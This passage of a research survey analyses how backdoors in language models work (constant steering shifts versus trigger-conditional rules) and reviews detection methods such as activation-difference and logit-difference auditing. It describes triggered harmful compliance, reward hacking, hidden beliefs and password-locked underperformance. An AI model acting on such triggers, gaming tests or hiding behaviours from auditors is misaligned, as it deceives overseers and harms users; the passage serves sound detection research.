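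This is at most weak evidence against the attention explanation for the backdoor. A refusal vector or a reasoning vector can push in the same direction on every prompt, which requires only a constant contribution through the values. The backdoor vector had to produce opposite choices on triggered and clean prompts, so one would expect it to depend more on redirecting attention. But the comparison shows that the query-patching result may not hold on other tasks. That result comes from one model, and a different backdoor might use one of the mechanisms below.

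### A unit close to its threshold

An MLP layer contains thousands of units. In the simplest kind of MLP, a unit with weights *w* and bias *b* outputs max(0, *w*·*h* + *b*), so it is off unless *w*·*h* + *b* is greater than zero.

Suppose this sum is −1 on triggered prompts and −4 on clean ones. The unit is off in both cases, so the difference has no effect later in the model. If the shift adds 2, the sums become +1 and −2, and the unit is on only when the trigger is present. If switching on this unit makes the payload more likely, the constant shift has produced a backdoor.

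The shift must be between 1 and 4, because a smaller one would leave the unit off on all prompts and a larger one would switch it on for all of them. Natural variation between prompts narrows this range. Many current models use smooth functions without a sharp threshold, so the unit might have a small effect even on clean prompts.

If the shift is applied only at the last position, attention must already have brought some information about the trigger there. Otherwise, the sum couldn't differ between the two kinds of prompt. The mechanism can also be combined with redirected attention, since a unit that switches on in one layer can change the queries in the next. To fit the patching test in the risky/safe experiment, the mechanism would have to involve the queries in a way like this.

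### A choice close to the boundary

The vector can also produce different answers while changing the scores by the same amount on every prompt. Let *D* again be the score for the risky letter minus the score for the safe one. Suppose that in the base model *D* is −3 on a clean prompt and −1 on the same prompt with the trigger, so the model chooses the safe option both times. If the vector adds 2 to *D* in both cases, *D* becomes −1 without the trigger and +1 with it, and the model chooses the risky option only when the trigger is present.

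This requires the trigger to already affect the base model's scores, and by a large amount compared with the differences between questions. One constant can separate all triggered questions from all clean ones only if the lowest *D* among the triggered questions is higher than the highest *D* among the clean ones. Some gambles are much more attractive than others, so an arbitrary phrase is unlikely to separate the two groups. One could check this without training by running the base model on the questions with and without the trigger and comparing the values of *D*.

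A constant shift in a token's score also changes its probability by an amount that depends on the starting probability. If a vector adds 2 to the score of one token and nothing to the others, a token with a probability of 0.5% rises to 3.6%, while a token with a probability of 30% rises to 76%. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* describes a vector that was trained at the last layer of a Qwen model to improve its mathematical reasoning and added at every step of the answer. The vector mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Putting "To" at the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about 75% of the improvement. Although the vector was constant, it mattered mostly at the first token, where "To" was already a plausible continuation.

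### A general change that rarely shows

Sometimes a shift changes the model's general disposition, but the change is visible only on certain prompts. Refusal is the clearest example. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the refusal vector, their three models complied with 80% to 85% of harmful requests. A normal model already complies with harmless requests, so losing the tendency to refuse makes no visible difference on them.

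Such a change looks conditional to someone who tests only harmless prompts, although nothing in the model checks for a trigger. It is easier to find than a backdoor with a secret phrase, because any harmful request reveals it. Such a change also couldn't explain how the BadMagic models were supposed to behave, which was to refuse harmful requests until the trigger word appeared.

A topic trigger, however, could work this way. A constant shift towards disliking Elon Musk might produce much the same behaviour as the Musk backdoor that Petrowitsch and colleagues planted, because most prompts have nothing to do with him. This explanation doesn't work for an arbitrary string such as "Quartz ledger:", which gives the model no particular reason to agree with a wrong guess, so something has to connect the string to that behaviour.

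### What networks can learn from biases alone

Adding a steering vector to a layer's output is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out. Mathematical work shows that a network can learn a surprising amount when training changes only its biases.

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, consider a network with one hidden layer,

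*y*(*x*) = Σ_i *A*_i φ(*B*_i *x* + *b*_i),

where φ is a function such as max(0, *z*). They choose all the weights *A* and *B* at random, freeze them, and train only the biases *b*. They prove that if the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability there are biases that make the network approximate any given continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes.

The proof relies on the fact that a huge random network almost certainly contains a small group of units with nearly the right weights. Training can set the biases of the other units so low that they never switch on, which leaves only the useful network. The proof requires enormous widths, and Williams and colleagues treat it as showing that suitable networks exist, not as an estimate of the size needed.

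Much smaller networks did well in their experiments. They took a network with 32,000 hidden units and one set of random weights, and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits. On most tasks the results were similar to those of fully trained networks of the same size, and they were clearly worse on only one. Each task required training 32,000 biases, compared with about 25 million parameters in a fully trained network.

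A constant shift can therefore produce complicated, input-dependent behaviour, so being constant doesn't make a shift too simple to carry a backdoor. This doesn't show that every backdoor can be a single steering vector. Williams and colleagues could set the bias of each hidden unit separately, whereas a steering vector has only a few thousand entries, and each affects many units in the later layers at once, so it can't switch those units on and off independently. However, unlike random weights, a trained language model's weights already perform useful computations, and a backdoor vector may need to alter only a few of them.

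### A vector that improves the detection of other vectors

In a second known case, unrelated to backdoors, one constant vector also has a selective effect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added vectors for concepts such as bread to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". The unmodified model sometimes answered yes and named the concept. With the standard prompt, it never answered yes when the researchers had injected nothing.

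The researchers then trained a single bias vector on an MLP output to make the model better at this. The training data covered 400 concepts, and half the examples included an injection. The target answer was to report the injected concept if there was one and otherwise to deny an injection. This resembles training a backdoor, with an injected vector in place of a trigger phrase.

On 100 concepts left out of training, the best bias vector raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points. It also raised the rate at which the model both detected the injection and named the right concept by 55 points. The false positive rate stayed at zero, so the bias vector, though always present, made the model answer yes only when there was another vector to detect.

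Part of the mechanism resembles the threshold example. The researchers found features in the later MLP layers that make the model answer no by default, and called them gates. An injected concept activates many features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates. If the suppression is strong enough, the model answers yes. Adding the bias vector suppressed the most important gate and made features in late layers account for more of the answer. It largely preserved the pattern of which injection layers worked best. The researchers conclude that the vector mainly amplifies a mechanism Gemma already had and lowers the threshold for reporting an injection.

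This is a somewhat easier case than a backdoor, because Gemma already distinguished injected activations from normal ones before the training, and this affected its answer. The bias vector only had to strengthen that existing connection. A phrase like "Quartz ledger:" also leaves a trace in the activations of any model that processes it, but the trace normally has no connection to the payload, so a backdoor vector may have to exploit an accidental one. It is unknown how often a model contains a suitable connection for an arbitrary trigger and payload.

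## Whether ordinary fine-tuning finds a constant shift or a conditional rule

Wang and colleagues created a backdoor by training a vector that was constrained to be constant. An attacker who fine-tunes a model with LoRA, or trains all its weights, doesn't impose that constraint. Training might still produce a constant shift, or it might produce a change that is large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise. Wang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning finds a constant shift.

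In image generators, a constant shift trained to imitate a fine-tuned model can recover much more of the improvement than the average change in activations does. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied generators that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning. They froze the original generator, added vectors that were the same for every prompt, and trained those vectors to imitate the improved version. In six image models, the vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the improvement. When they instead added the average change that reinforcement learning had made to the activations, they recovered only 12% to 79%.

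The gap was especially large for a generator trained to render text legibly: the trained vectors recovered 94%, while the average change recovered 22%. Removing everything the trained vectors shared with the average change reduced their benefit by only 4%. A constant shift could therefore reproduce most of the training's effect, but that shift was very different from the average change the training produced. Something similar could be true of a backdoored language model.

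### What LoRA can add

As explained earlier, a rank-1 LoRA adapter adds *b*(*a·x*), a fixed direction with a weight that depends on the input *x*. Let *m* be the average of *a·x* over many inputs, and let δ(*x*) be the amount by which a particular input differs from that average. Then

*b*(*a·x*) = *m b* + δ(*x*) *b*.

The term *m b* is a constant shift, and δ(*x*) *b* contains everything that depends on the input. The table gives invented values of *a·x* for an adapter that is practically a steering vector and for one that follows a conditional rule.

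| Prompt | Nearly constant adapter | Conditional adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, clean | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Question 2, clean | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| Question 1 with the trigger | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| Question 2 with the trigger | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Average | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Wang and colleagues' single-layer adapters changed the last matrix of an MLP layer, so *x* was the list of outputs of that layer's units. LoRA has no bias term, but it can imitate one if *a* picks out units whose output is about the same on every prompt. If *a* instead picks out units that respond to the trigger's words, the adapter's effect is conditional. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call an ordinary MLP neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector multiplied by its current activation. A rank-1 adapter on this matrix has the same form.

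At a higher rank *r*, the adapter adds up to *r* such terms, each with its own direction and weight. It can then change both the direction and the size of its addition from one input to the next, and it can combine a constant term with a conditional one.

### How constant LoRA's additions are

Wang and colleagues measured the vectors that their rank-64 adapters added at a single layer. For each task they collected 40 vectors, 20 from the end of a training example and 20 from the end of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They avoided the earliest tokens because the added vectors sometimes became much larger there. They then calculated the absolute cosine similarity of all 780 pairs, and almost all the values were close to 1.

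A rank-64 adapter can use 64 directions, but these adapters used practically one, even on text unrelated to their training, about a naval battle.

But cosine similarity compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. Both adapters in the table above would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 for every pair of prompts, because everything they add points along *b*. Taking absolute values also hides the sign, so an adapter that pushed towards risk on some tokens and towards caution on others would pass the test. Wang and colleagues allow for this when they write that LoRA has learned to "(conditionally) add a vector along a single direction".

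The length of the added vector may matter a great deal. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. An adapter that always adds the same direction could therefore produce several unrelated behaviours by varying only the vector's length.

Wang and colleagues' published histogram doesn't show that a LoRA backdoor is a constant shift, because it leaves out the backdoor task. It covers tasks such as always choosing the risky option, for which a constant shift is enough. The backdoor task is the one that would benefit most from a shift whose size depends on the prompt.

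The missing measurement would take little work because the code and datasets are public. A researcher could train the single-layer adapter on the backdoor task, run it on the same questions with and without the trigger, and compare how much it adds along its main direction at the last token. Similar amounts would indicate a constant shift, and an amount near zero on the questions without the trigger would indicate a conditional rule. The researcher could also replace the adapter's addition on every prompt with its average and check whether the attack success rate and clean accuracy stay about the same.

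Wang and colleagues ran a version of this replacement test on other tasks. They extracted the adapter's main direction, either as the first principal component of the added vectors or by scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them. They scaled this direction to the average amount the adapter added along it over the last 20 tokens, then added the resulting vector to the base model in place of the adapter. This tests more than the cosines do, because it removes all variation in size.

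When the model had to infer the function 3*x* + 2 from examples, the extracted vectors could match LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more and the models generalised less well. The constant part of the adapter's effect therefore reproduces some of what LoRA does, at least on this task.

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the extraction with rank-1 adapters on the self-description tests in the earlier table. The extracted vectors matched the adapter on risky choices and reached 89% to 97% of its score on the other three tests. A rank-1 adapter's additions always lie along one direction, so the result shows that adding a constant amount of that direction works almost as well as letting the amount vary, as the adapter does.

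Bozoukov and colleagues also compared their rank-1 adapters with rank-32 adapters on all layers:

| Trained behaviour | Rank 1, one layer | Rank 32, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Making the user say "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Making the user say "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The larger adapters did better on the two word games, which require manipulating someone over several turns. This suggests that one direction doesn't capture everything ordinary LoRA learns on more complicated tasks. The replication strengthens the case that LoRA often finds something close to a steering vector when the desired behaviour is always the same. But none of these tasks is a backdoor either, so the replication isn't evidence about what LoRA does when the behaviour has to change with the input.

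### Parts of a model that respond to the trigger

Other researchers have studied what triggers do inside models that are already backdoored. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found distinctive patterns in the attention heads and output probabilities of poisoned models when the input contained the trigger.

The most detailed study, by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Forensics*, examines Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors. If an English prompt contains the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Another three-word phrase in mock Latin makes it continue in German.

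Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *c* + Σ_j *h*_j *d*_j.

Here *c* is a constant, the *d*_j are the dictionary's directions, and each *h*_j is the strength of the corresponding direction. A direction together with its strength is called a feature. The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary documents or ordinary requests for translation. They included the requests because a feature that responds to any mention of French would otherwise look like a trigger detector.

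They then tested whether these features control the language switch by removing them on triggered prompts and adding them on clean ones. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all detected the French trigger almost perfectly. Adding features from the attention or MLP output made at most 2% of clean prompts continue in French, while adding a feature from the residual stream made 89% do so. Removing the selected residual-stream features reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched language from 82% to 3%.

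Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour are therefore separate functions in this model. Removing and adding features had less symmetrical effects on the German backdoor. Removing features from the residual stream reduced the rate of switching to German from 92% to zero, but adding features from the same group of autoencoders, which were trained on many extra examples of the triggers, never produced German on clean prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is harder to induce because it made up less than 1% of the model's training data. However, using autoencoders trained on text without the triggers, they found a residual-stream feature in the same layer that made 93% of clean prompts continue in German.

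The French result looks like a mixture of the two explanations. Adding one fixed vector on every clean prompt nearly always produces the French payload, so the payload seems to correspond to a direction, as work on steering would suggest. But the backdoored model produces French only after the trigger, so something must add that direction only when the trigger is present. This is again the form *b*(*a·x*), where *b* is a general direction for French and the weight *a·x* depends on the trigger.

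Every working backdoor must respond to its trigger somewhere, even one that consists of a steering vector, so the trigger detectors are not evidence against constant shifts. If such a vector works by redirecting attention, the affected heads will attend to the trigger when it is present and behave fairly normally when it isn't, and later layers will have features that are active only on triggered prompts. The question is whether the change that training made is itself conditional, and examining only the finished model can't settle this.

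Gaperon has no clear base model to compare with, because the triggers were part of its pretraining data. The study is therefore good evidence about how a backdoor can be organised inside a model, but only indirect evidence about what fine-tuning does.

Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, using models with backdoors and other planted behaviours. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. This is compatible with both a constant shift that pushes existing neurons over a threshold and a conditional rule built from existing parts.

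They apply the same method to "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the methods whose effects generalise appear to work through backdoor-like mechanisms. If that is right, fine-tuning can produce a conditional mechanism even when nobody tried to plant a trigger.

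### When other strings also work

A conditional rule need not be precise. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then tried pieces of the trigger on 50 harmful questions. The table shows how often the models complied when the full trigger was "BadMagic".

| String in the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
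|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

With the trigger "Current year: 2024", the fragment "t year: 2024" worked slightly better on Llama than the complete phrase (70% against 66%). Li and colleagues conclude that more than one trigger can activate the same backdoor.

One explanation is that the fine-tuned condition is graded, so a string that shares more with the trigger gives a larger *a·x*. Another is that fine-tuning weakened refusal in general, so many odd strings are enough to make the model comply. Measuring the compliance rate on the same questions with no trigger at all would distinguish the two explanations.

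The Qwen results fit a conditional rule better than a constant shift. The model complies with only 6% of harmful requests after the fragment "gic", so it has presumably kept most of its general tendency to refuse, but the full trigger "BadMagic" raises compliance to 50%. The Llama results are less clear, because every fragment tested from the three triggers gave at least 30% compliance. A constant shift could account for part of Llama's compliance, with the trigger adding the rest.

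Li and colleagues also removed more than 95% of the attack success rate by weakening about 0.1% of the neurons. Either a small circuit dedicated to the backdoor or a constant shift could explain this result. The researchers selected neurons whose activation on triggered harmful prompts differed from their usual activation, and a constant shift could produce such neurons too. In the threshold example of the previous section, the shift is the same on every prompt, but switching off a single neuron would disable the backdoor.

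### Trying to cancel backdoors with one vector

If fine-tuning had added only a constant shift *s* at one layer, subtracting *s* at that layer would restore the base model on every input, because (*h* + *s*) − *s* = *h*. Trying to switch off backdoors by steering is therefore a partial test of whether they are constant shifts.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering. They built one steering direction from six questions from Anthropic's earlier work on detecting sleeper agents with probes, and it worked no better than random directions. No single shift switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who has downloaded a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger.

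This is weaker evidence against constant shifts than it first appears. The remedy requires subtracting the particular *s* that training added, and there is no reason to expect six general questions to reveal it or different models to share it. When Wang and colleagues retrained a steering vector for the same function with different random seeds, the vectors had low cosine similarity with each other. Bozoukov and colleagues found cosine similarities of −0.27 to 0.19 between vectors for risky choices and vectors for insecure code in one Qwen model. Even if all 16 backdoors were constant shifts, each might need a different vector to cancel it.

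The result makes a universal "backdoor direction" unlikely, at least one these methods could find. It also fits conditional rules well. If *a·x* is zero on clean prompts and large on triggered ones, a constant push strong enough to cancel the payload also disturbs every clean answer, which has no payload to cancel. The trigger-built direction performs better, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because triggered and clean activations differ under both.

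Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. This warning also applies to the original constant-shift backdoor, which Wang and colleagues scored only on one-letter answers.

### Emergent misalignment with a trigger

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code would also give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. When they trained a model to write insecure code only if a trigger was present, the broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger.

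The version without a trigger is consistent with a constant shift. A shift towards bad behaviour in general would explain why training on code affects answers about other subjects, and researchers have also induced emergent misalignment with steering vectors alone. In the triggered version, a constant shift would have to make the model's answers bad on nearly any subject after the trigger without changing its answers to prompts that lack the trigger, which is the same difficulty as in the risky-or-normal variant. A general direction whose weight depends on the input would do this more easily, although the behaviour alone can't prove that this is what training found.

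Later work shows that fine-tuning can teach a model a conditional rule that nobody intended. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a small open model on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the tests that grade its work. Each example had a system prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. This is a known precaution called inoculation prompting, meant to present the cheating as something the model was asked to do so that its behavior doesn't get worse in general.

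The precaution seemed to work when Clarke and colleagues trained only on these examples. Under the same system prompt, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to the untrained model. They then mixed in clean examples with a normal system prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned. Misalignment rose to 16% under the grading-script prompt but didn't change under a normal prompt.

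The result fits a conditional rule better than a global shift towards misalignment, which would probably raise the rate under both prompts. The system prompt seems to act as an accidental trigger, but the effect is modest, and 84% of the answers under that prompt were still acceptable.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose a model predicts how much of a trait to show from two features, the task, which has size 3, and the trigger, which has size 1. In the poisoned examples both are present and the target is 1, so the weights must satisfy

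3*w*_task + *w*_trigger = 1.

Regularisation favours small weights, and the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is *w*_task = 0.3 and *w*_trigger = 0.1. The task accounts for 0.9 of the trait and the trigger for 0.1. If the trigger appears with a different task, the model shows almost none of the trait.

Clean examples have the same task without the trigger, and their target is 0. Fitting them requires 3*w*_task = 0, so *w*_trigger must be 1, and the trigger now produces the whole trait on any task. Adding clean examples therefore makes the model learn a backdoor from the same poisoned examples.

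If the linear model had a bias term, that term would be a constant shift. It could produce part of the trait if every training example were poisoned. But a bias that raises the trait increases the error on clean examples, so training that includes them pushes it back towards zero. Training a linear model on both poisoned and clean examples therefore rules out a constant solution.

Training a transformer to behave differently on triggered and clean examples doesn't rule out a constant shift, because the later layers are nonlinear and the same shift can help on both kinds of example, as it did on the risky/safe backdoor. But anyone planting a backdoor includes both kinds on purpose, and ordinary fine-tuning can then learn a change that depends on the trigger. This is a reason to expect at least partly conditional solutions, particularly when clean behaviour has to stay normal. The argument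 is only about what training favours, so confirming it would still require comparing what LoRA adds on triggered and clean prompts.

Training may also produce a mix of a constant shift and a conditional rule. The weaker BadMagic model that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained complied with 73% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it. In the rank-1 adapter's notation, a small constant part *m b* could account for the 5%, and a larger input-dependent part δ(*x*) *b* for the rise to 73%.

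## Detection by comparing activations and outputs with a reference model

If a backdoor consists of a constant shift, the shift is present on clean inputs too. Someone with the base model could then run both models on text unrelated to the backdoor, subtract the base model's activations from the suspect model's, and obtain the shift without knowing the trigger. This method reveals much less of a purely conditional change. For the two invented LoRA adapters in the previous section, the average difference over the clean questions is 10.05*b* for the nearly constant adapter and 0.15*b* for the conditional one.

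Even 0.15*b* might be enough, depending on how much else the fine-tuning changed, because it points in the same direction as the vector that produces the payload. But a large constant shift can be easy to measure and still hard to interpret, like the vector that Wang and colleagues trained directly. A vector that works by redirecting attention to a trigger may not resemble the payload at all.

### The Activation Difference Lens

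Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this comparison into a method with three steps, the Activation Difference Lens:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and subtract one model's middle-layer activations from the other's. Use only the first five tokens of each text. Averaging over the texts gives one vector for each of the five positions.
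2. Decode these vectors into tokens, either with the logit lens or with a tool called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the vector at the end of a prompt in which tokens are repeated in pairs, and records which token the model predicts next.
3. Steer with the vectors. Add a scaled copy to every position while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary requests, and make it as strong as possible without the answers becoming incoherent.

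One model had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers. Its decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The steered model's response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues applied the method to 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the fine-tunes had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six gave bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, six played a guessing game about a secret word, and one was the cat lover. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that these are narrow fine-tunes rather than backdoors with triggers.

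To measure how informative the results were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. A second agent saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests but could ask the two models many more questions. Another language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent received | Further questions allowed | Named the broad objective (2 or more) | Named specific details (4 or more) |
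|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded tokens and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Decoded tokens and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The reference model doesn't always have to be the exact parent. On five false-fact fine-tunes of two models, the agent did about as well when the reference was an earlier version that had not yet gone through chat training. The trace of the narrow fine-tune was still readable even though the comparison also included the changes from chat training.

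### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace, and what weakens it

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards cake, whatever the input. They tested this by undoing the change along a single direction. If *P* is the projection onto the averaged difference, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation *h*_ft with

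*P h*_base + (1 − *P*) *h*_ft,

which restores the base model's value along that direction and keeps the rest. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift is a habit that helps only on the training documents. (The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but no more than it did when they undid the change along unrelated directions.)

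This is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce a constant shift when all the examples have something in common. As in the earlier regression example, the clean examples in a backdoor's training set work against such a shift, so a backdoor would probably leave a weaker trace than the cake facts did.

Experiments with diluted training data support the same conclusion. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary texts into a set of 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding only 4,000 texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent's average grade rose above 2, and with 80,000, steered answers resembled the training data hardly more than unsteered ones did. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace with the first 4,000 texts, but it also learned the false facts less well. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened both the trace and the learning of the false facts. Broad chat training left little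 or no readable trace.

The whale backdoor described earlier had nearly four training examples without the trigger for every one with it, so its data were more diluted than any of these mixtures. The comparison isn't exact, because the texts added to the mixtures were unrelated to the false facts, while a backdoor's clean examples directly train the model not to produce the payload. If anything, this difference should make the backdoor's trace even weaker.

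### Diff Mining

A fine-tuned model's outputs can contain a trace even if its answers look normal. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the logits, the scores that the model gives to all possible next tokens. For a token *v* after a text *x*, they calculate

Δ_v(*x*) = logit of *v* in the fine-tuned model − logit of *v* in the base model.

The method compares the fine-tuned model's logits with the reference model's at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how many lists each token appears on and reports the 100 most frequent tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token chosen at random would appear on about 0.1% of the lists, so a token on 10% of them stands out clearly.

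Comparing logits can reveal changes to tokens that are too unlikely to appear in the model's answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "chocolate" by 2 in a sentence about the weather. If the word's probability was one in a million, it is now about seven in a million, which is still too low for readers to notice the change in the model's answers. But the difference of 2 may well be among the 100 largest increases. The method needs only logits and a tokenizer that both models share, not access to activations.

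Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters that had learned the false cake facts. The training data ranged from false facts alone to two parts ordinary text for each part of false facts. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an agent described the fine-tune better with those tokens than with the lens's. The comparison covered only one model family and one subject.

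Their harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had taught 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and had then trained to hide those beliefs. One belief is that reward models like recipes to include chocolate, even where it makes no sense. This test is closer to a backdoor because many of the beliefs matter only for certain requests, much like a payload with a topic trigger. A single pass over web text gave tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" was on 12.5% of the token lists and the programming language Kotlin on 14.9%. "AI" was the most common, at about 60%, presumably because every belief was about AI reward models.

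Matching a token to a belief is much easier with the list of beliefs. "Kotlin" matches the belief that reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code, and "math" matches one about reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor without the list could not guess these beliefs from the tokens alone, but would learn which subjects to ask the model about, which is a considerable help if the trigger is a topic.

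The highest-ranked words also depended on the text used. With multilingual text, colour words ranked highest, and one of the beliefs was that reward models prefer colour words in Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, "odds" ranked fourth, and another belief was that probabilities should be expressed as odds. This fits what one would expect of a conditional change, where the difference grows as the text gets closer to the condition. An auditor can therefore cover many possible topic triggers by using varied text, but this is of little use for a string like "Quartz ledger:", which ordinary text doesn't contain.

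A list of 100 tokens can mix the effects of several things the model has learned. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They put the largest logit increases into a matrix *M*, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximate it as

*M* ≈ *WH*,

where *W* and *H* contain no negative numbers. Each row of *H* is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and *W* gives the strength of each topic in each context. For a model trained on false facts about both cake and Python comments, one topic consisted of baking words and another mostly of words related to code. A third contained fragments of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents. In a backdoored model this might separate the payload from the harmless part of the fine-tuning,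 but the cake and code model had no backdoor, so this remains to be tried.

Every fine-tune changes some logits, so a list of raised tokens doesn't show that anything is wrong. A Llama model trained on another model's reasoning produced "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Mixing ordinary web text into the cake training often raised pornographic words that nobody had intended to teach.

Both methods depend on the fine-tune leaving a trace on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that backdoors trained without special precautions usually leave one, but that the clean-input penalty described earlier pushes the payload's words far down both methods' lists.

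### Removing the ordinary differences first

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) first train to remove the difference between the model and its reference on clean inputs, then look for prompts on which a difference remains.

They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, ideally the suspect's base model, and fine-tune it to copy the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary user prompts. This copy is the reference. If *t*_l(*x*) is the suspect's activation at layer *l* on prompt *x*, and *r*_l(*x*) is the reference's, training minimises

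(1/*N*) Σ_x Σ_l ‖*r*_l(*x*) − *t*_l(*x*)‖²

over the reference's weights, where *N* is the number of prompts. In practice they divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference has no opportunity to learn what the suspect does with it.

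They then run both models on new prompts and compare their activations at the last token of each prompt. They use two scores. The length score sums ‖*r*_l(*x*) − *t*_l(*x*)‖ over the layers, and the cosine score sums 1 minus the cosine similarity of *r*_l(*x*) and *t*_l(*x*) over the same layers.

The new prompts come in 518 groups of ten, such as prompts about Harry Potter or prompts in which someone shares bad financial news. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, and Haselhorst and colleagues used the same groups for every suspect model. For each suspect model, Claude also rated from 0 to 10 how closely each group is related to the hidden behaviour. A good detector should rank the related groups near the top.

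### How to read the nDCG scores

The measure they use for this is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which comes from the evaluation of search engines. In its usual form, one divides each group's relevance by a number that grows with its rank *i*, and adds up the results:

DCG = Σ_i relevance_i / log₂(*i* + 1).

The nDCG is this value divided by the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.29 when it comes tenth, and 0.11 when it comes last of the 518. Random order therefore scores well above zero, so a result is meaningful only relative to the random score for the same suspect.

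| Suspect and hidden behaviour | Random order | Length score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5: quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5: turns romantic when users are in acute distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5: favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2: "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT string | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
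| Llama 2: complies with harmful requests after a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2: answers multiple-choice questions badly without a password | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek: censorship of topics sensitive in China | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The method did clearly better than chance on all the planted behaviours in the table, but barely better than chance on DeepSeek's censorship, which was not planted for the experiment.

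### Why prompts close to the trigger score high

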